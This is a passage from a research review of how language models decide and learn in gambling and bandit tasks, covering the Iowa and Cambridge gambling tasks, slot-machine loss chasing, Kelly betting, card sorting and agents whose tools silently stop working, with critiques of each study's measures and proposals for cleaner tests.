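With the classic payoffs, a player with people's average values ($\alpha = 0.32$, $\lambda = 1.10$) would prefer deck B, which loses money overall, while a player with Claude's values ($\alpha = 0.94$, $\lambda = 1.17$) would prefer deck D. If a \$100 win counts as 1, nine ordinary cards from B are worth 9. With people's values, the penalty card, a net loss of \$1,150, is worth $-1.10 \times 11.5^{0.32} = -2.4$, so ten cards from B come to +6.6, against +5.8 for D. With Claude's values, B is worth about −2.5 and D about +2.5.

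The paper concludes that every model except GPT-4o reacted more strongly to penalties than people did. The difference was small for Claude and Gemini, whose average $\lambda$ was 1.17 and 1.19, compared with 1.10 for people, who varied widely. It was much larger only for the two reasoning models, o4-mini (1.49) and DeepSeek-R1 (1.87). The models did better mainly because they weighed penalties almost in proportion to their size.

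They also remembered penalties for longer. The paper's "learning rate" is actually the share of a past result's weight that remains after each round. After ten rounds, a penalty keeps 3% of its weight at the human average of 0.71 and more than half at Claude's 0.94. The longer memory helps when a deck has only one penalty in every ten cards.

### Whether the models recognised the test

The Iowa task is famous, so any large model's training data probably includes descriptions of it. A model that has learned that the decks with smaller wins make money overall can identify them after drawing just one card from each deck.

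Li and colleagues changed the story and the payoffs and rotated the order of the options to make the test harder to recognize. But they kept the four options, the loan of 2,000 and the pattern of one or five penalties in ten cards. They also kept the original hint that some options are worse than others and that a player who avoids the worst can still win. A model that knows the test could easily identify it from these details. The researchers also tried 19 variations on GPT-4o, including multiplied scores and a medical setting. These kept the same structure, and GPT-4o's play changed little.

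The learning speeds are better evidence of whether the models were applying a remembered answer. Suppose a model chose only bad decks for ten rounds and only good ones for the other 70. The fitted line would rise by 0.82 points per round, and no player that settles completely within ten rounds can produce a steeper one. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 all had steeper lines, so on average they took more than ten rounds to settle. This is slow for a player applying a remembered answer, though memory may still have helped them somewhat. The test also can't rule out that GPT-4o and o4-mini were applying a remembered answer.

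A more direct check would reverse the relationship, so that the decks with the larger wins also have the better average. A model that relies on memory would then avoid the best decks, while one that learns from the results should do about as well as before.

### Learning more from gains than from losses

Other experiments suggest that a model can learn too little from bad results. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude 1.3, a model from 2023, choose between two slot machines in each of four casinos. It answered with a single letter and no reasoning. A machine paid either 50 cents or nothing, with a 25% or 75% chance of winning. The researchers then fitted a learning rule to its choices:

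$$V \leftarrow V + \begin{cases} \alpha^{+}(r - V) & \text{if } r > V \\ \alpha^{-}(r - V) & \text{if } r < V \end{cases}$$

$V$ is the estimated value of a machine and $r$ is the latest payoff. The fitted learning rate was 0.87 for better-than-expected payoffs ($\alpha^{+}$) and 0.10 for worse-than-expected ones ($\alpha^{-}$), so better-than-expected payoffs moved the estimate far more.

If $V$ starts at 25 cents, one win raises it to about 47. Each loss then lowers it by only a tenth, so it takes six losses in a row to get back to 25. Over a long game, the rule's estimate for the 25% machine averages about 37 cents, although the machine's true average is 12.5. Its estimate for the 75% machine averages about 48 cents, compared with a true average of 37.5. The better machine still gets the higher estimate, so a player with such a lopsided rule can learn the task. Claude's regret fell from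 9 cents a round to 5.

Claude learned more from good results than bad ones on the machine it had chosen. When the prompt also showed what the other machine would have paid, Claude learned more from bad results than good ones on that machine. Both tendencies favour the choice it had already made. When the history described someone else playing, Claude weighted good and bad results equally. A small change in wording, such as writing "you played", can therefore change how a model uses a record of past results.

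Schubert and colleagues found similar asymmetries in published data from people, and in small networks they trained to earn as much as possible in these games. The networks outperformed both Claude and people, so the asymmetry may be a good strategy in this setting. But the apparent asymmetry could also come from a tendency to repeat the last choice, which would look like ignoring losses. The fitted rule has no separate term for repetition, unlike the one Zhang and colleagues used for bandits. Repetition would also explain why the asymmetry disappeared when someone else was playing.

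Newer evidence doesn't settle whether models in general favour good news. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports the opposite tendency when models estimate patients' risk. Worsening evidence moved the estimates more than matched improving evidence did, by about 5 percentage points when the evidence was subtle and 20 when it was strong. Those models were judging patients, not the results of their own choices, so the two findings don't contradict each other, but they do make it unsafe to correct every model for the same bias.

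Whether a model treats a payoff as a loss can also depend on the other payoffs. Hayes and colleagues found signs of this even in a model without fine-tuning, so the habit does not come only from training models to be helpful assistants. Models may also switch options more readily when payoffs are negative, as the crop and clothing games showed. A test of reactions to losses should therefore keep the range of payoffs the same across conditions.

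### How much to bet when the odds are known

In the Cambridge Gambling Task, unlike the Iowa task, the player chooses how much to bet and knows the odds. A coin is in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. The player guesses the colour of that box and bets between 5% and 95% of its points at even money. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people bet about a quarter of their points when the boxes were split six to four, and more as the odds improved. The reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% at every split. GPT-4o usually bet less than half, and Gemini 1.5 Pro less than 30%.

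Whether betting 90% is reckless depends on the goal. Betting the maximum gives the highest average score, because a few enormous totals make up for many small ones. A player who wants steady growth should bet much less. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, describe the standard rule for this, the Kelly criterion, which gives the best fraction of one's money to bet as

$$f^* = \frac{bp - (1-p)}{b}$$

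where $p$ is the chance of winning and $b$ is the profit per dollar bet if the player wins. At even odds and a 60% chance, $f^*$ is 20%. After three wins and two losses, a player who always bets 20% turns 100 points into 111. A player who always bets 95% is left with about 2.

On a machine that loses money on average, $f^*$ is negative, and not betting also gives the highest average score. If a model knows the odds, neither goal justifies continuing to play.

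### A slot machine that loses 10% of every bet

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) used such a machine in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*. The paper's NeurIPS 2026 version covers six models, all small or from earlier generations. The model starts each game with \$100 and can bet or stop in every round. A bet has a 30% chance of returning three times its size. On average, a bet loses 10 cents per dollar ($0.3 \times 3 - 1 = -0.10$), so a player who knows the odds should stop at once.

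Some of the prompts didn't state the odds, and a player can't realistically discover them by playing. A one-dollar bet loses 10 cents on average, with a standard deviation of about \$1.37, so it would take roughly 750 rounds for the average loss to equal two standard errors. A small trial bet is defensible in these games, and continuing to play can't be blamed on a failure to learn the payoffs.

The researchers measured loss chasing by the share of the balance that the model bets. Let $s_t$ be the bet in round $t$ divided by the balance before it, and let $N$ be the number of lost rounds after which the model bet again or could have done. With the sum taken over those $N$ rounds, the measure is

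$$\text{loss chasing} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} \max\left(0, \frac{s_{t+1}}{s_t} - 1\right)$$

Suppose a model with \$100 bets \$10 and loses, bets \$20 of its remaining \$90 and loses, bets \$10 of \$70 and loses, and then bets \$15 of \$60. It has bet 10%, 22.2%, 14.3% and 25% of its balance. The first change is a rise of 122%, the second is a fall and counts as zero, and the third is a rise of 75%. The loss-chasing score is the average of these three values, $(1.22 + 0 + 0.75)/3 = 0.66$.

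A player who bet \$10 every time would score 0.13 over the same three losses, because the same bet is a larger share of a smaller balance. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret the measure as exposure to risk after a loss. The measure also counts falls as zero, so if a player varies its bets at random, its increases after losses are never offset by its decreases. Applying the same measure after wins helps to show how much of the score is a reaction to losing. When the models could choose their bets, the share rose by 58% after a single loss and 28% after a single win. With a fixed bet, the figures were 10% and zero.

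### Fixed and variable bets

In one condition every bet was \$10. In the other, the model chose any amount from \$5 to \$100. Each model played 1,600 games in each condition, across 32 prompts.

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed bet | Bankrupt, variable bet | Average rounds, variable | Average bet, variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | 5.5 | \$24 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | 7.6 | \$11 |
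| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 3.9 | \$45 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | 27.5 | \$18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 28.5 | \$20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | 7.7 | \$24 |

These differences exaggerate the effect of choice. With a fixed \$10 bet, a model needs at least ten rounds to lose \$100, and the models usually stopped before that. A model with a variable bet can lose \$100 in one round. About two fifths of Gemini's bankruptcies came from one large first bet, before it had any losses to chase.

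Lee and colleagues gave both conditions the same maximum bet. In the fixed condition, the model had to bet the maximum or stop. In the variable condition, it could bet any amount up to the maximum. They tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 50 games per condition. Averaged across the three models, the bankruptcy rate was 7 to 45 percentage points higher with variable bets at all four maximums. With a \$70 maximum, switching from fixed to variable bets raised the rate from 0% to 40% for GPT-4o mini, from 2% to 56% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 20% to 62% for Gemini.

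Part of this difference came from the models' refusal to play for high fixed stakes. GPT-4o mini bet in only 36% of its games when every bet was \$70. Gemini is a fairer comparison because it played every game in both conditions. When it could choose the size of its bets, it bet less per round (\$48 against \$65) but played twice as many rounds and went bankrupt three times as often.

Another experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, added one freedom at a time.

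| Rule | Bankrupt | Bet again after first loss | Average bet | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet fixed at \$70 | 2% | 18% | \$68 | 1.0 |
| Model picks a bet once, up to \$70 | 5% | 45% | \$37 | 1.9 |
| Model picks a new bet each round, up to \$70 | 85% | 100% | \$31 | 15.9 |
| Model picks a new bet each round, up to \$100 | 80% | 100% | \$31 | 15.1 |

Letting the model choose its bet once made little difference to bankruptcies, and neither did raising the maximum bet. Bankruptcies jumped when the model could choose again after seeing a result. The researchers attribute this to loss chasing, since the model could then raise its bet after a loss. But the average bet was lowest under the two rules with the most bankruptcies. The results show more clearly that being able to adjust the bet kept Llama playing. It usually stopped when it could only repeat a costly bet but always continued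 when it could try a different amount, and continuing to play a losing game often leads to bankruptcy.

### Prompts that invite play

The 32 prompts came from adding up to five elements to a basic description of the game. The elements were an instruction to the model to set its own target, an instruction to maximise its reward, a hint that there might be a hidden pattern, the payout, and the chance of winning. Across four of the models, the bankruptcy rate with variable bets rose from 11.5% with none of these elements to 59.0% with all five. The experiment with equal maximums used all five. With the basic prompt instead, two of its three models never went bankrupt at any maximum.

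The objection that the prompts encouraged gambling is therefore largely right about how often the models gambled. It does less to weaken the claim that models can be led into gambling, because people who deploy agents do give them targets. In a separate investment game with three losing gambles and a safe exit, telling the models to set a target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. The models also raised their explicit targets during play in roughly a quarter to a third of those games. Letting the models choose the bet had a much smaller effect in this game and mostly made games longer, so its large effect on the slot machine may not hold for other games.

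Giving the models the odds helped only slightly: among prompts with the same number of elements, the bankruptcy rate was 5 to 8 percentage points lower when they included both the payout and the chance of winning. It helped more to tell the models that the game loses money on average and that stopping immediately is best, which Lee and colleagues did in a test with a \$70 maximum. With variable bets, bankruptcy fell from 32% to 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15% to 0% for Gemma, but Llama still went bankrupt in 47% of games, down from 82%.

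The word "addiction" in the paper's title describes only behaviour, and the paper explicitly makes no claim about craving, withdrawal or suffering. Its evidence from the models' written reasons is weaker than its evidence from their bets because it relies on a keyword search for words such as "recover". One of the paper's examples of this language comes from GPT-4.1 mini, which mentioned the temptation to win back losses but then warned that "increasing bets rapidly can lead to depleting funds". The researchers could also raise Llama's and Gemma's bets by taking the average difference in internal activity between bold and cautious bets and adding it to the models' activity. This identifies an influence on bet size, which can exist without a craving.

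### Why success with decks doesn't carry over

A model that does well on the Iowa task could still do badly on the slot machine, because the two reward different behavior. In the Iowa task, the player has to keep drawing and two of the four decks are profitable, so it earns more as it learns about the decks. The slot machine has no profitable bet. Searching for a better option usually helps in a bandit task, but a player that keeps searching for a better bet size here loses, on average, 10% of what it bets.

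The hint in the Iowa prompt, that a player can still win no matter how much they have lost, is true of the decks. It would also be misleading for a slot machine, because it closely matches what gamblers who chase their losses believe.

The published results don't show this contrast within a single model, since the Iowa experiment used larger models than the slot-machine experiment. Size, generation and prompts could explain much of the difference. To separate them, a tester would have to give the same model both tasks under the same reasoning setting.

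### Newer models

Models released since then are much better at turning down a bad bet when they know the odds. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, offered models a choice between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble. GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5-nano took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average than the sure amount, and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less. GPT-4o mini, one of the models tested on the slot machine, took the gamble 54% of the time when it was worth less. The newer models would probably do better on a slot machine with stated odds, but the choices in this study were separate and none came after a run of losses.

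The same experiment suggests that asking models how they feel about losses can be misleading. When rating single outcomes, most models gave stronger ratings to gains than to losses of the same size, but when making choices, they weighted the two almost equally.

Newer models are not always more cautious. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four OpenAI models with 747 people over 90 choices between a sure amount and a gamble, showing the result after each choice. Gambling increased from GPT-4 to GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, which gambled about as often as people. By GPT-4.1, losses counted slightly less than equal gains. More gambling was not necessarily worse play, because a player that maximised its average winnings would have gambled in 55% of these rounds. All four models are now old, and none is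 a reasoning model.

The closest test of betting by 2026 models is KellyBench, in which agents bet on a past season of English football. The agents can write code, study past matches and build models to predict results. Grady and colleagues gave each agent £220 to bet over 120 matchdays and required at least one bet on each matchday. Every model lost money on average over five runs, and the best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%. Several models went broke in some runs, and only 3 of 25 runs ended in profit.

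The agents couldn't quit, but they could bet a penny. Betting a penny on every matchday would have lost them at most £1.20, or about 0.5% of their starting money. By this standard, even the best model bet too much. The bookmakers' margin of about 5% made profit difficult, and an agent that misjudged its own predictions would lose money even if it didn't chase losses. Grady and colleagues found that the agents allowed too little for errors in their estimates and adapted poorly when a strategy failed. All the runs used the same season, so luck in that season's matches affected all the results.

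### Isolating the reaction to a loss

Frozen histories can separate loss chasing from the effects of a shrinking balance. Suppose a slot-machine player starts with \$100 and bets \$10 twice. If it wins and then loses, its balance goes to \$120 and then \$110. If it loses and then wins, its balance goes to \$90 and then \$110. A tester can show the model each history and ask for its next bet. The final balance, the number of wins and the earlier bets are identical, so a consistently larger bet after the first history is a reaction to having just lost.

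Raising a bet after a loss is sometimes correct, and a good test should include such a case. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three slot machines that pay double. One wins 50% of the time and breaks even, and another wins 35% of the time and loses money. The third starts at a 40% chance of winning, which rises by 5 percentage points with each loss, up to 80%. After three losses the chance is 55%, so a bet has a positive expected value. If the prompt states these rules, a sensible player should avoid the 35% machine and bet more after losses only on the machine whose odds improve. A model that raises its bets after losses on all three machines is chasing losses regardless of the odds.

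## Testing whether old feedback is kept, and dropped when the game changes

A player should give old results as much weight as new ones if payoffs are fixed, and less if they can change. How much less depends on how often the game changes, which the player rarely knows. *DARLING* (2026), which develops an algorithm for changing environments, describes the trade-off between forgetting too much, which makes estimates noisy, and forgetting too little, which leaves them biased after a change. Some algorithms keep all results until a statistical test detects a change and then start again, rather than forgetting at a fixed rate. Whether a model's memory is too long or too short therefore depends on the game and on the information the model has about it.

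### How fast a result fades

Researchers often measure forgetting with the Rescorla–Wagner model, which psychologists developed to explain how animals learn associations. It updates the estimate $V$ of the chosen option after each result $r$ in the same way as the rule fitted to Claude 1.3's slot-machine choices, but with a single learning rate $A$:

$$V \leftarrow V + A(r - V) = (1-A)V + A\,r$$

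The learning rate $A$ lies between 0 and 1. Each update multiplies the old estimate by $1-A$ and adds the latest result with weight $A$. A result's weight therefore falls to $A(1-A)^k$ after $k$ further results.

A second formula, called softmax, turns the estimates into choices. With two options, X and Y, it is

$$P(X) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\tau (V_X - V_Y)}}$$

where a higher $\tau$ makes choices follow the estimates more closely.

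Suppose a machine gives 1 point 80% of the time for 50 rounds and 20% of the time after that, and the player chooses it every round. The table compares a plain average, a low learning rate and a high learning rate.

| | Plain average | $A = 0.1$ | $A = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the latest result, round 50 | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| Weight of a result 10 rounds old, round 50 | 2% | 3.5% | 0.05% |
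| Standard error of the estimate before the change | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Rounds after the change until the estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.5, on average | 50 | 7 | 1 |

The player with the high learning rate reacts to a change almost at once, but it also overreacts. Two losses in a row cut its estimate by three quarters even if the machine hasn't changed. The plain average is the most accurate while the odds stay fixed, but it is by far the slowest to recover after they change. Guiomar and colleagues' memory parameter also measures how old feedback fades, but only in short games with fixed odds.

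### An early lead that lasts a hundred rounds

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* reports on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model, which answered with a single token and so had no room to reason. In each of 100 rounds, the model visited Planet X or Planet Y and found either gold or nothing. In one game both planets paid 25% of the time. In the other, X paid 75% of the time and Y 25%. The researchers ran each condition 200 times and called a run stubborn if the model chose one planet at least 80% of the time. These are the results at temperature 0:

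| Model | Stubborn runs, equal planets | Switched after a loss, equal planets | Switched after a loss, unequal planets | Chose the better planet, unequal planets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 97% | 3% | 2% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 95% | 3% | 1% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 9% | 10% | 96% |

With equal planets, a player loses about 75 of a game's 100 rounds, so a model that switches after 3% of its losses switches about twice per game. The models nearly always visited X first, and the researchers conclude that an early win was often enough to keep them there.

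At a temperature of 1, DeepSeek chose X an average of 50% of the time, almost the same as the 49% for people in an earlier experiment. But the standard deviation between runs was 45 percentage points for DeepSeek and 18 for people. With a spread that large around 50%, most of DeepSeek's runs must have consisted almost entirely of X or almost entirely of Y.

Staying on one planet didn't lower the models' totals, which were as good as any other player's, because both planets were equally rewarding. It was still poor play, because the models had too little information to establish that the planets were equal. When a planet fails three times out of four, a player has good reason to learn more about the other one.

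The game with unequal planets is harder to interpret because the better planet was always X, which the models tended to visit first. Their high scores therefore reflect both learning and a preference for X. The researchers also criticise the models for rarely re-checking Y. That criticism is fair only if the odds might change, because in a fixed game a model with a long record of wins on X has little reason to go back to Y.

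### Slow learning or plain repetition

The researchers fitted the Rescorla–Wagner model to these choices. The typical learning rate was between 0.09 and 0.22 with equal planets and between 0.17 and 0.33 with unequal ones. In all but one condition, $\tau$ was almost exactly 5, the highest value the fit allowed. The researchers conclude that the models learned slowly and chose almost deterministically, so early luck led to a lasting preference.

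With equal planets, however, the fitted values can't reproduce what the models did. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, as the reported totals suggest, the estimate for a planet that wins 25% of the time stays around 0.25, and the other planet's estimate can't fall below 0. With $\tau = 5$, softmax then gives the favourite a probability of at most about $1/(1+e^{-1.25})$, or 78%. A player following this rule would leave its favourite at least one round in five, far more often than the models did. The formula fits much better with unequal planets, where an estimate of 0.75 gives a probability of 98%. Something besides the estimates probably kept the models on one planet in the equal game, and the obvious candidate is a tendency to repeat the last choice.

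Leaving repetition out of a fit can distort learning rates, as it may have done for Claude 1.3. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, simulated players who learned equally from good and bad results but also tended to repeat their choices. A fit without a repetition term wrongly showed that these players learned more from good results. The same apparent bias appeared in an experiment with 143 people per condition, and it vanished when the researchers added a repetition term. The term had to cover several past choices, because one that covered only the last choice, like the one in Zhang and colleagues' formula, left some of the bias in place. However, the bias survived the correction in one of two published datasets that had seemed to show it. The *Rigidity* researchers list a repetition term among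 their next steps, so for now their learning rates are best read as describing stubborn play without identifying its cause.

A reversal is a more direct test because it distinguishes a slow learner, which eventually switches, from a player that only repeats itself. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) used two options that gave a reward 80% and 20% of the time, and swapped these odds after 50 rounds. A rule that repeated the last choice with a fixed probability predicted an adaptive player's next move fairly well, since adaptive players also repeat most of their choices, but it failed to adapt to the swap when it played by itself. Similarly, Centaur, the language model trained on human choices, predicted choices better than Llama 3.1 70B, the model it was built from, but reversed less reliably, and in some runs never reversed. Researchers should therefore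 test whether a fitted rule can play the whole game by itself before they treat it as an explanation.

Another way to rule out repetition is to use a task without choices. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) describes a test in which the model sees up to 100 rolls of a loaded die and predicts the next one. The favoured face changes at roll 51. The model has no earlier choices to repeat, so any slow adjustment must come from how it weighs the rolls.

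### Two learning rates with opposite meanings

It is tempting to compare these learning rates with those in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, where the models' values on the Iowa Gambling Task were between 0.86 and 0.99. The models in that study might then seem to learn several times faster. But the "learning rate" that Li and colleagues fitted is the share of a result's weight that remains after each round, so a high value means slow forgetting, while in the Rescorla–Wagner model it means fast forgetting. Their rule for the value $E_j$ of deck $j$ is

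$$E_j(t) = A \cdot E_j(t-1) + \delta_j(t)\,u(t)$$

Here $u(t)$ is the value of the latest result, and $\delta_j(t)$ is 1 if the player chose deck $j$ and 0 otherwise.

Replacing $A$ with $1-A$ doesn't make the figures comparable either. Under Li and colleagues' decay rule, the estimates for all four decks fade every round, even for decks the player ignores. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule fitted to the planet game, an estimate changes only when the player visits that planet, so a bad first impression of Y wouldn't fade while the player avoided it. The rules also differ in scale. Results add up under the decay rule, so the estimate for a deck that gives a value of 1 every time approaches $1/(1-A)$, or about 17 at $A = 0.94$. Under Rescorla–Wagner it approaches 1. Comparing the two groups of models would require fitting one rule to both sets of choices. Even then, the groups would differ because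 the models in the Iowa task wrote out reasons and those in the planet game couldn't.

### Perseveration and sensible caution

Perseveration means continuing with a choice or rule after feedback has shown that it no longer works. It can be hard to tell when feedback has shown this. Suppose a player knows that button A wins 80% of the time and button B 20%, and that there is a 1% chance before each round that these odds swap permanently. A loss on A is four times as likely after a swap as before it. By Bayes' rule, one loss raises the probability of a swap to only 4%, two in a row to 17%, three to 46% and four to 78%. A sensible player should therefore stay with A through three straight losses and switch to B after the fourth. If swaps were more common, the player should switch sooner.

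A tester can calculate the round by which a good player would have switched, and count only choices of the old option after that round as perseveration. The test also needs a control group that plays the same game without the change, because an agent that often picks the wrong option anyway will do so after a change too. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) adds that, to show that an agent adapts, a test must compare different ways of keeping the history and include cases in which outdated history causes failure.

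*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) counts a response as perseverative whenever a model returns to any rule that feedback has excluded since the last change. The usual definition covers only the rule that was correct before the change. The broader count includes ordinary lapses of memory, so it will tend to make a model look more perseverative.

### Card sorting with a warning

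The best-known test of perseveration, or sticking to an old rule after it stops working, is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player matches each new card to one of four others by colour, shape or number. The player isn't told which of the three is the rule, only whether each match was correct. After a run of correct matches, the rule changes without warning. Feedback is always accurate, so a single error after a long run of correct matches shows that the rule has changed.

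Early models adapted badly when the game changed. In a 2024 experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo was correct 25.1% of the time after a hidden switch, about the same as choosing randomly among four cards, according to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026). In 2025, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the reasoning model o4-mini all made more correct matches over 64 rounds than 120 people did. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, did about as well as the people.

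The models other than DeepSeek-R1 made more perseverative errors than other errors, while people did the opposite. The models' pattern is mostly a sign of good play rather than rigidity. The rule changed after eight correct matches in a row, and a player who doesn't anticipate the change will get the next card wrong by applying the old rule. The player then has two rules left to try and makes another half an error on average. If every card separates the three rules, an excellent player goes through about six changes in 64 rounds and makes about six perseverative errors and four others. People made more of the other errors because they were less consistent.

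The prompt also made the task easier, because it included a warning that the rule "changes periodically" and an instruction to adjust after error messages. To improve performance, the researchers also kept the models' own earlier reasons in the history. The results show that these models could switch rules when they had been told to expect changes and the feedback was unambiguous, but agents in ordinary work often have neither advantage.

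### Tools that silently stop working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapted card sorting to agents that use software tools. The agent handled scheduling requests with three groups of tools, A, B and C, which looked equivalent. Only one group worked at a time, and calls to the others failed. Group A worked for the first 15 turns and B for the next 25. Ye then copied each session and continued it in three ways: B kept working, A started working again, or C worked for the first time. Because all three versions shared the same history, differences between them came from which group worked next.

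The table gives the share of turns in which the agent never called the working group. Each figure covers 16 runs, with reasoning set to medium effort where the provider allowed it.

| Model (2026) | B keeps working | Back to A | C for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6% | 25% | 34% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0% | 0% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19% | 17% | 57% |

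The control matters most for Gemini, which missed the working group in 19% of turns even when nothing had changed. MiMo had no trouble going back to A, which suggests it wasn't stuck on B, but it struggled to switch to C, which had never worked before. This is also a failure to drop old feedback, though the outdated lesson is that C doesn't work rather than that B does. DeepSeek is closer to classic perseveration, because it tended to commit to one group early and stay with it whether or not that group worked.

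Ye's main measure, the share of calls that went to the working group, can mislead on its own. GPT-5.5 scored only 25% after the switch to C, but it often called all three groups in the same turn and completed 87% of its tasks, more than any other model. It scored only 52% even when B kept working, so much of its low score was not due to the switch. Calling several tools is a sensible precaution if any of them might fail, but it is wasteful if calls are slow or expensive. This test had no penalty for extra calls.

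Ye also tried prompting agents to reuse the last tool that worked and to switch groups after a failure. With this prompt, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek never missed a newly working group, so they had been able to switch all along. MiMo still missed it in 44% of turns and Gemini in 52%.

### When a known factor changes direction

In card sorting and Ye's test, one rule or tool group replaces another, but real changes are often partial. In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to choose how strongly to intervene in a series of cases from fields such as manufacturing and healthcare. A hidden rule determined the best action from a few relevant factors. Partway through, one factor replaced another, and a third began to have the opposite effect. In a hypothetical factory, for example, vibration might replace humidity as a reason for maintenance, and high temperature might change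 from a reason to intervene more strongly to a reason to hold back.

The agent could test made-up cases at any time and kept those results in its history. It also saw how well its actions on real cases turned out, but by default the harness removed the details of those cases. Accuracy was scaled so that random choice scored 0% and perfect play scored 100%. The best of eight models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached 67%, and GPT-6 Sol reached 62%.

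Six of the models had learned enough before the change for their accuracy to fall noticeably after it. It fell by an average of 27 percentage points in the first batch of cases after the change. Some drop is reasonable, since the models had no warning, but in the last two batches they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. Removing the change raised accuracy by 6 points on average and by 15 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It made almost no difference to GPT-6 Sol, which must have lost most of its points because it hadn't fully learned the rules.

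The researchers asked agents to describe the rule shortly before the change and again at the end. In 17.7% of episodes, agents identified the replaced factor and its replacement but missed the reversed effect. In only 4.1%, they identified the reversed effect but missed the replacement. The scoring may explain part of this gap, because an agent gets credit for a reversal only if it had the direction right both before and after the change. A reversal is also easy to overlook because the factor still matters, so an agent that checks only whether temperature has an effect won't notice that the effect has reversed.

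Agents gave exactly the same description both times in 36% of the episodes that the researchers could compare, and GPT-6 Luna did so in 66% of its episodes. The surest way to detect a change in this game is to repeat an old test and see whether the result differs. GPT-6 Luna did this less than once per episode, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did it about ten times. Most of the stronger models recognized the change better in episodes where they repeated more tests. But forcing agents to run more tests of their own choosing lowered accuracy by 2 points on average, so the number of tests was not the main problem.

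A longer history could also hurt performance. When Wang and colleagues kept all past cases in the prompt, most models improved considerably, but Qwen3.8-27B got worse. It had almost stopped running its own tests, and the researchers suggest that it trusted old cases that no longer applied.

### Opponents that adapt

A learning opponent also changes the game, because the best reply shifts whenever the opponent's strategy does. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and other non-reasoning models play one another repeatedly in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. After each round, a model saw what each possible action would have earned, so it didn't need to explore. In most games, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, and it was often lower than that of standard algorithms.

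This is weaker evidence of adaptation than it sounds, because the researchers measured regret against playing the best single action in every round. Suppose two machines pay 80% and 20% of the time and swap rates halfway through 100 rounds. Either machine alone brings 50 wins on average, so a player who never switches has an expected regret of zero. Park and colleagues also define dynamic regret, which compares the player with the best action in each round. By that measure, the same player falls 30 wins short on average. If the opponent is learning, neither measure accounts for how a different move would have changed the opponent's later moves.

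GPT-4 was good at spotting regular changes. In one test, a 10-point loss alternated between two actions until, at some point, action 1 began to lose 10 points every time. When GPT-4 saw the full list of rounds, it did better than it would have by always choosing the same action. When it saw only each action's total loss, it did much worse than standard algorithms. The totals are misleading because after round 1, action 2 has the lower total but loses 10 points in round 2. Summaries that seemed to help GPT-4 in games with fixed payoffs can therefore remove the information it needs when payoffs change. However, in *Reflection-Bench* (2024), every model missed a regular pattern of reversals in a two-armed bandit over 20 blocks.

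GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo failed against an opponent designed to exploit them. In each round, the model stated its probability of choosing each of two actions, and the opponent then assigned a loss of 10 points to the more likely action and 0 to the other. Over $T$ rounds the two actions' losses add up to $10T$, so the better action loses at most $5T$. A model that always gives its favourite a 60% chance loses $6T$ on average, so its regret (its loss beyond that of the better action) averages at least 1 point per round. A model can avoid this only by keeping its probabilities close to 50:50. Better memory wouldn't have helped, because the models lost by favouring one action.

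When opponents might cooperate, an agent may choose not to adjust its play. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), Gemini Pro agents bid for shares of a resource over ten rounds, with a prompt that explained how low bids could benefit everyone. One agent earned a profit of 0.57 by bidding 0.1 against the other's 0.2. If the other agent bid 0.2 again, its best reply would have been about 0.43, for a profit of 0.94. It stayed at 0.1, writing that it aimed to persuade the other agent to match it, which would earn each of them 0.90 a round. Judged one round at a time, this looks like a failure to learn. In another version without the advice about low bids, agents told to maximise their total profit also changed their actions very slowly, and the outcome depended on their first moves. Their moves alone don't show whether they were being patient or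 perseverating.

Scripted opponents remove this ambiguity because they can't be persuaded. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs, each with a pattern that an attentive player could exploit. The leading models tracked their opponents in more sophisticated ways than people did. Each program kept the same pattern throughout the game, so the experiment tested learning a pattern more than unlearning one. To test unlearning, an experimenter could switch a program to a new pattern halfway through and compare the model's play with its play in games where the pattern stays the same.

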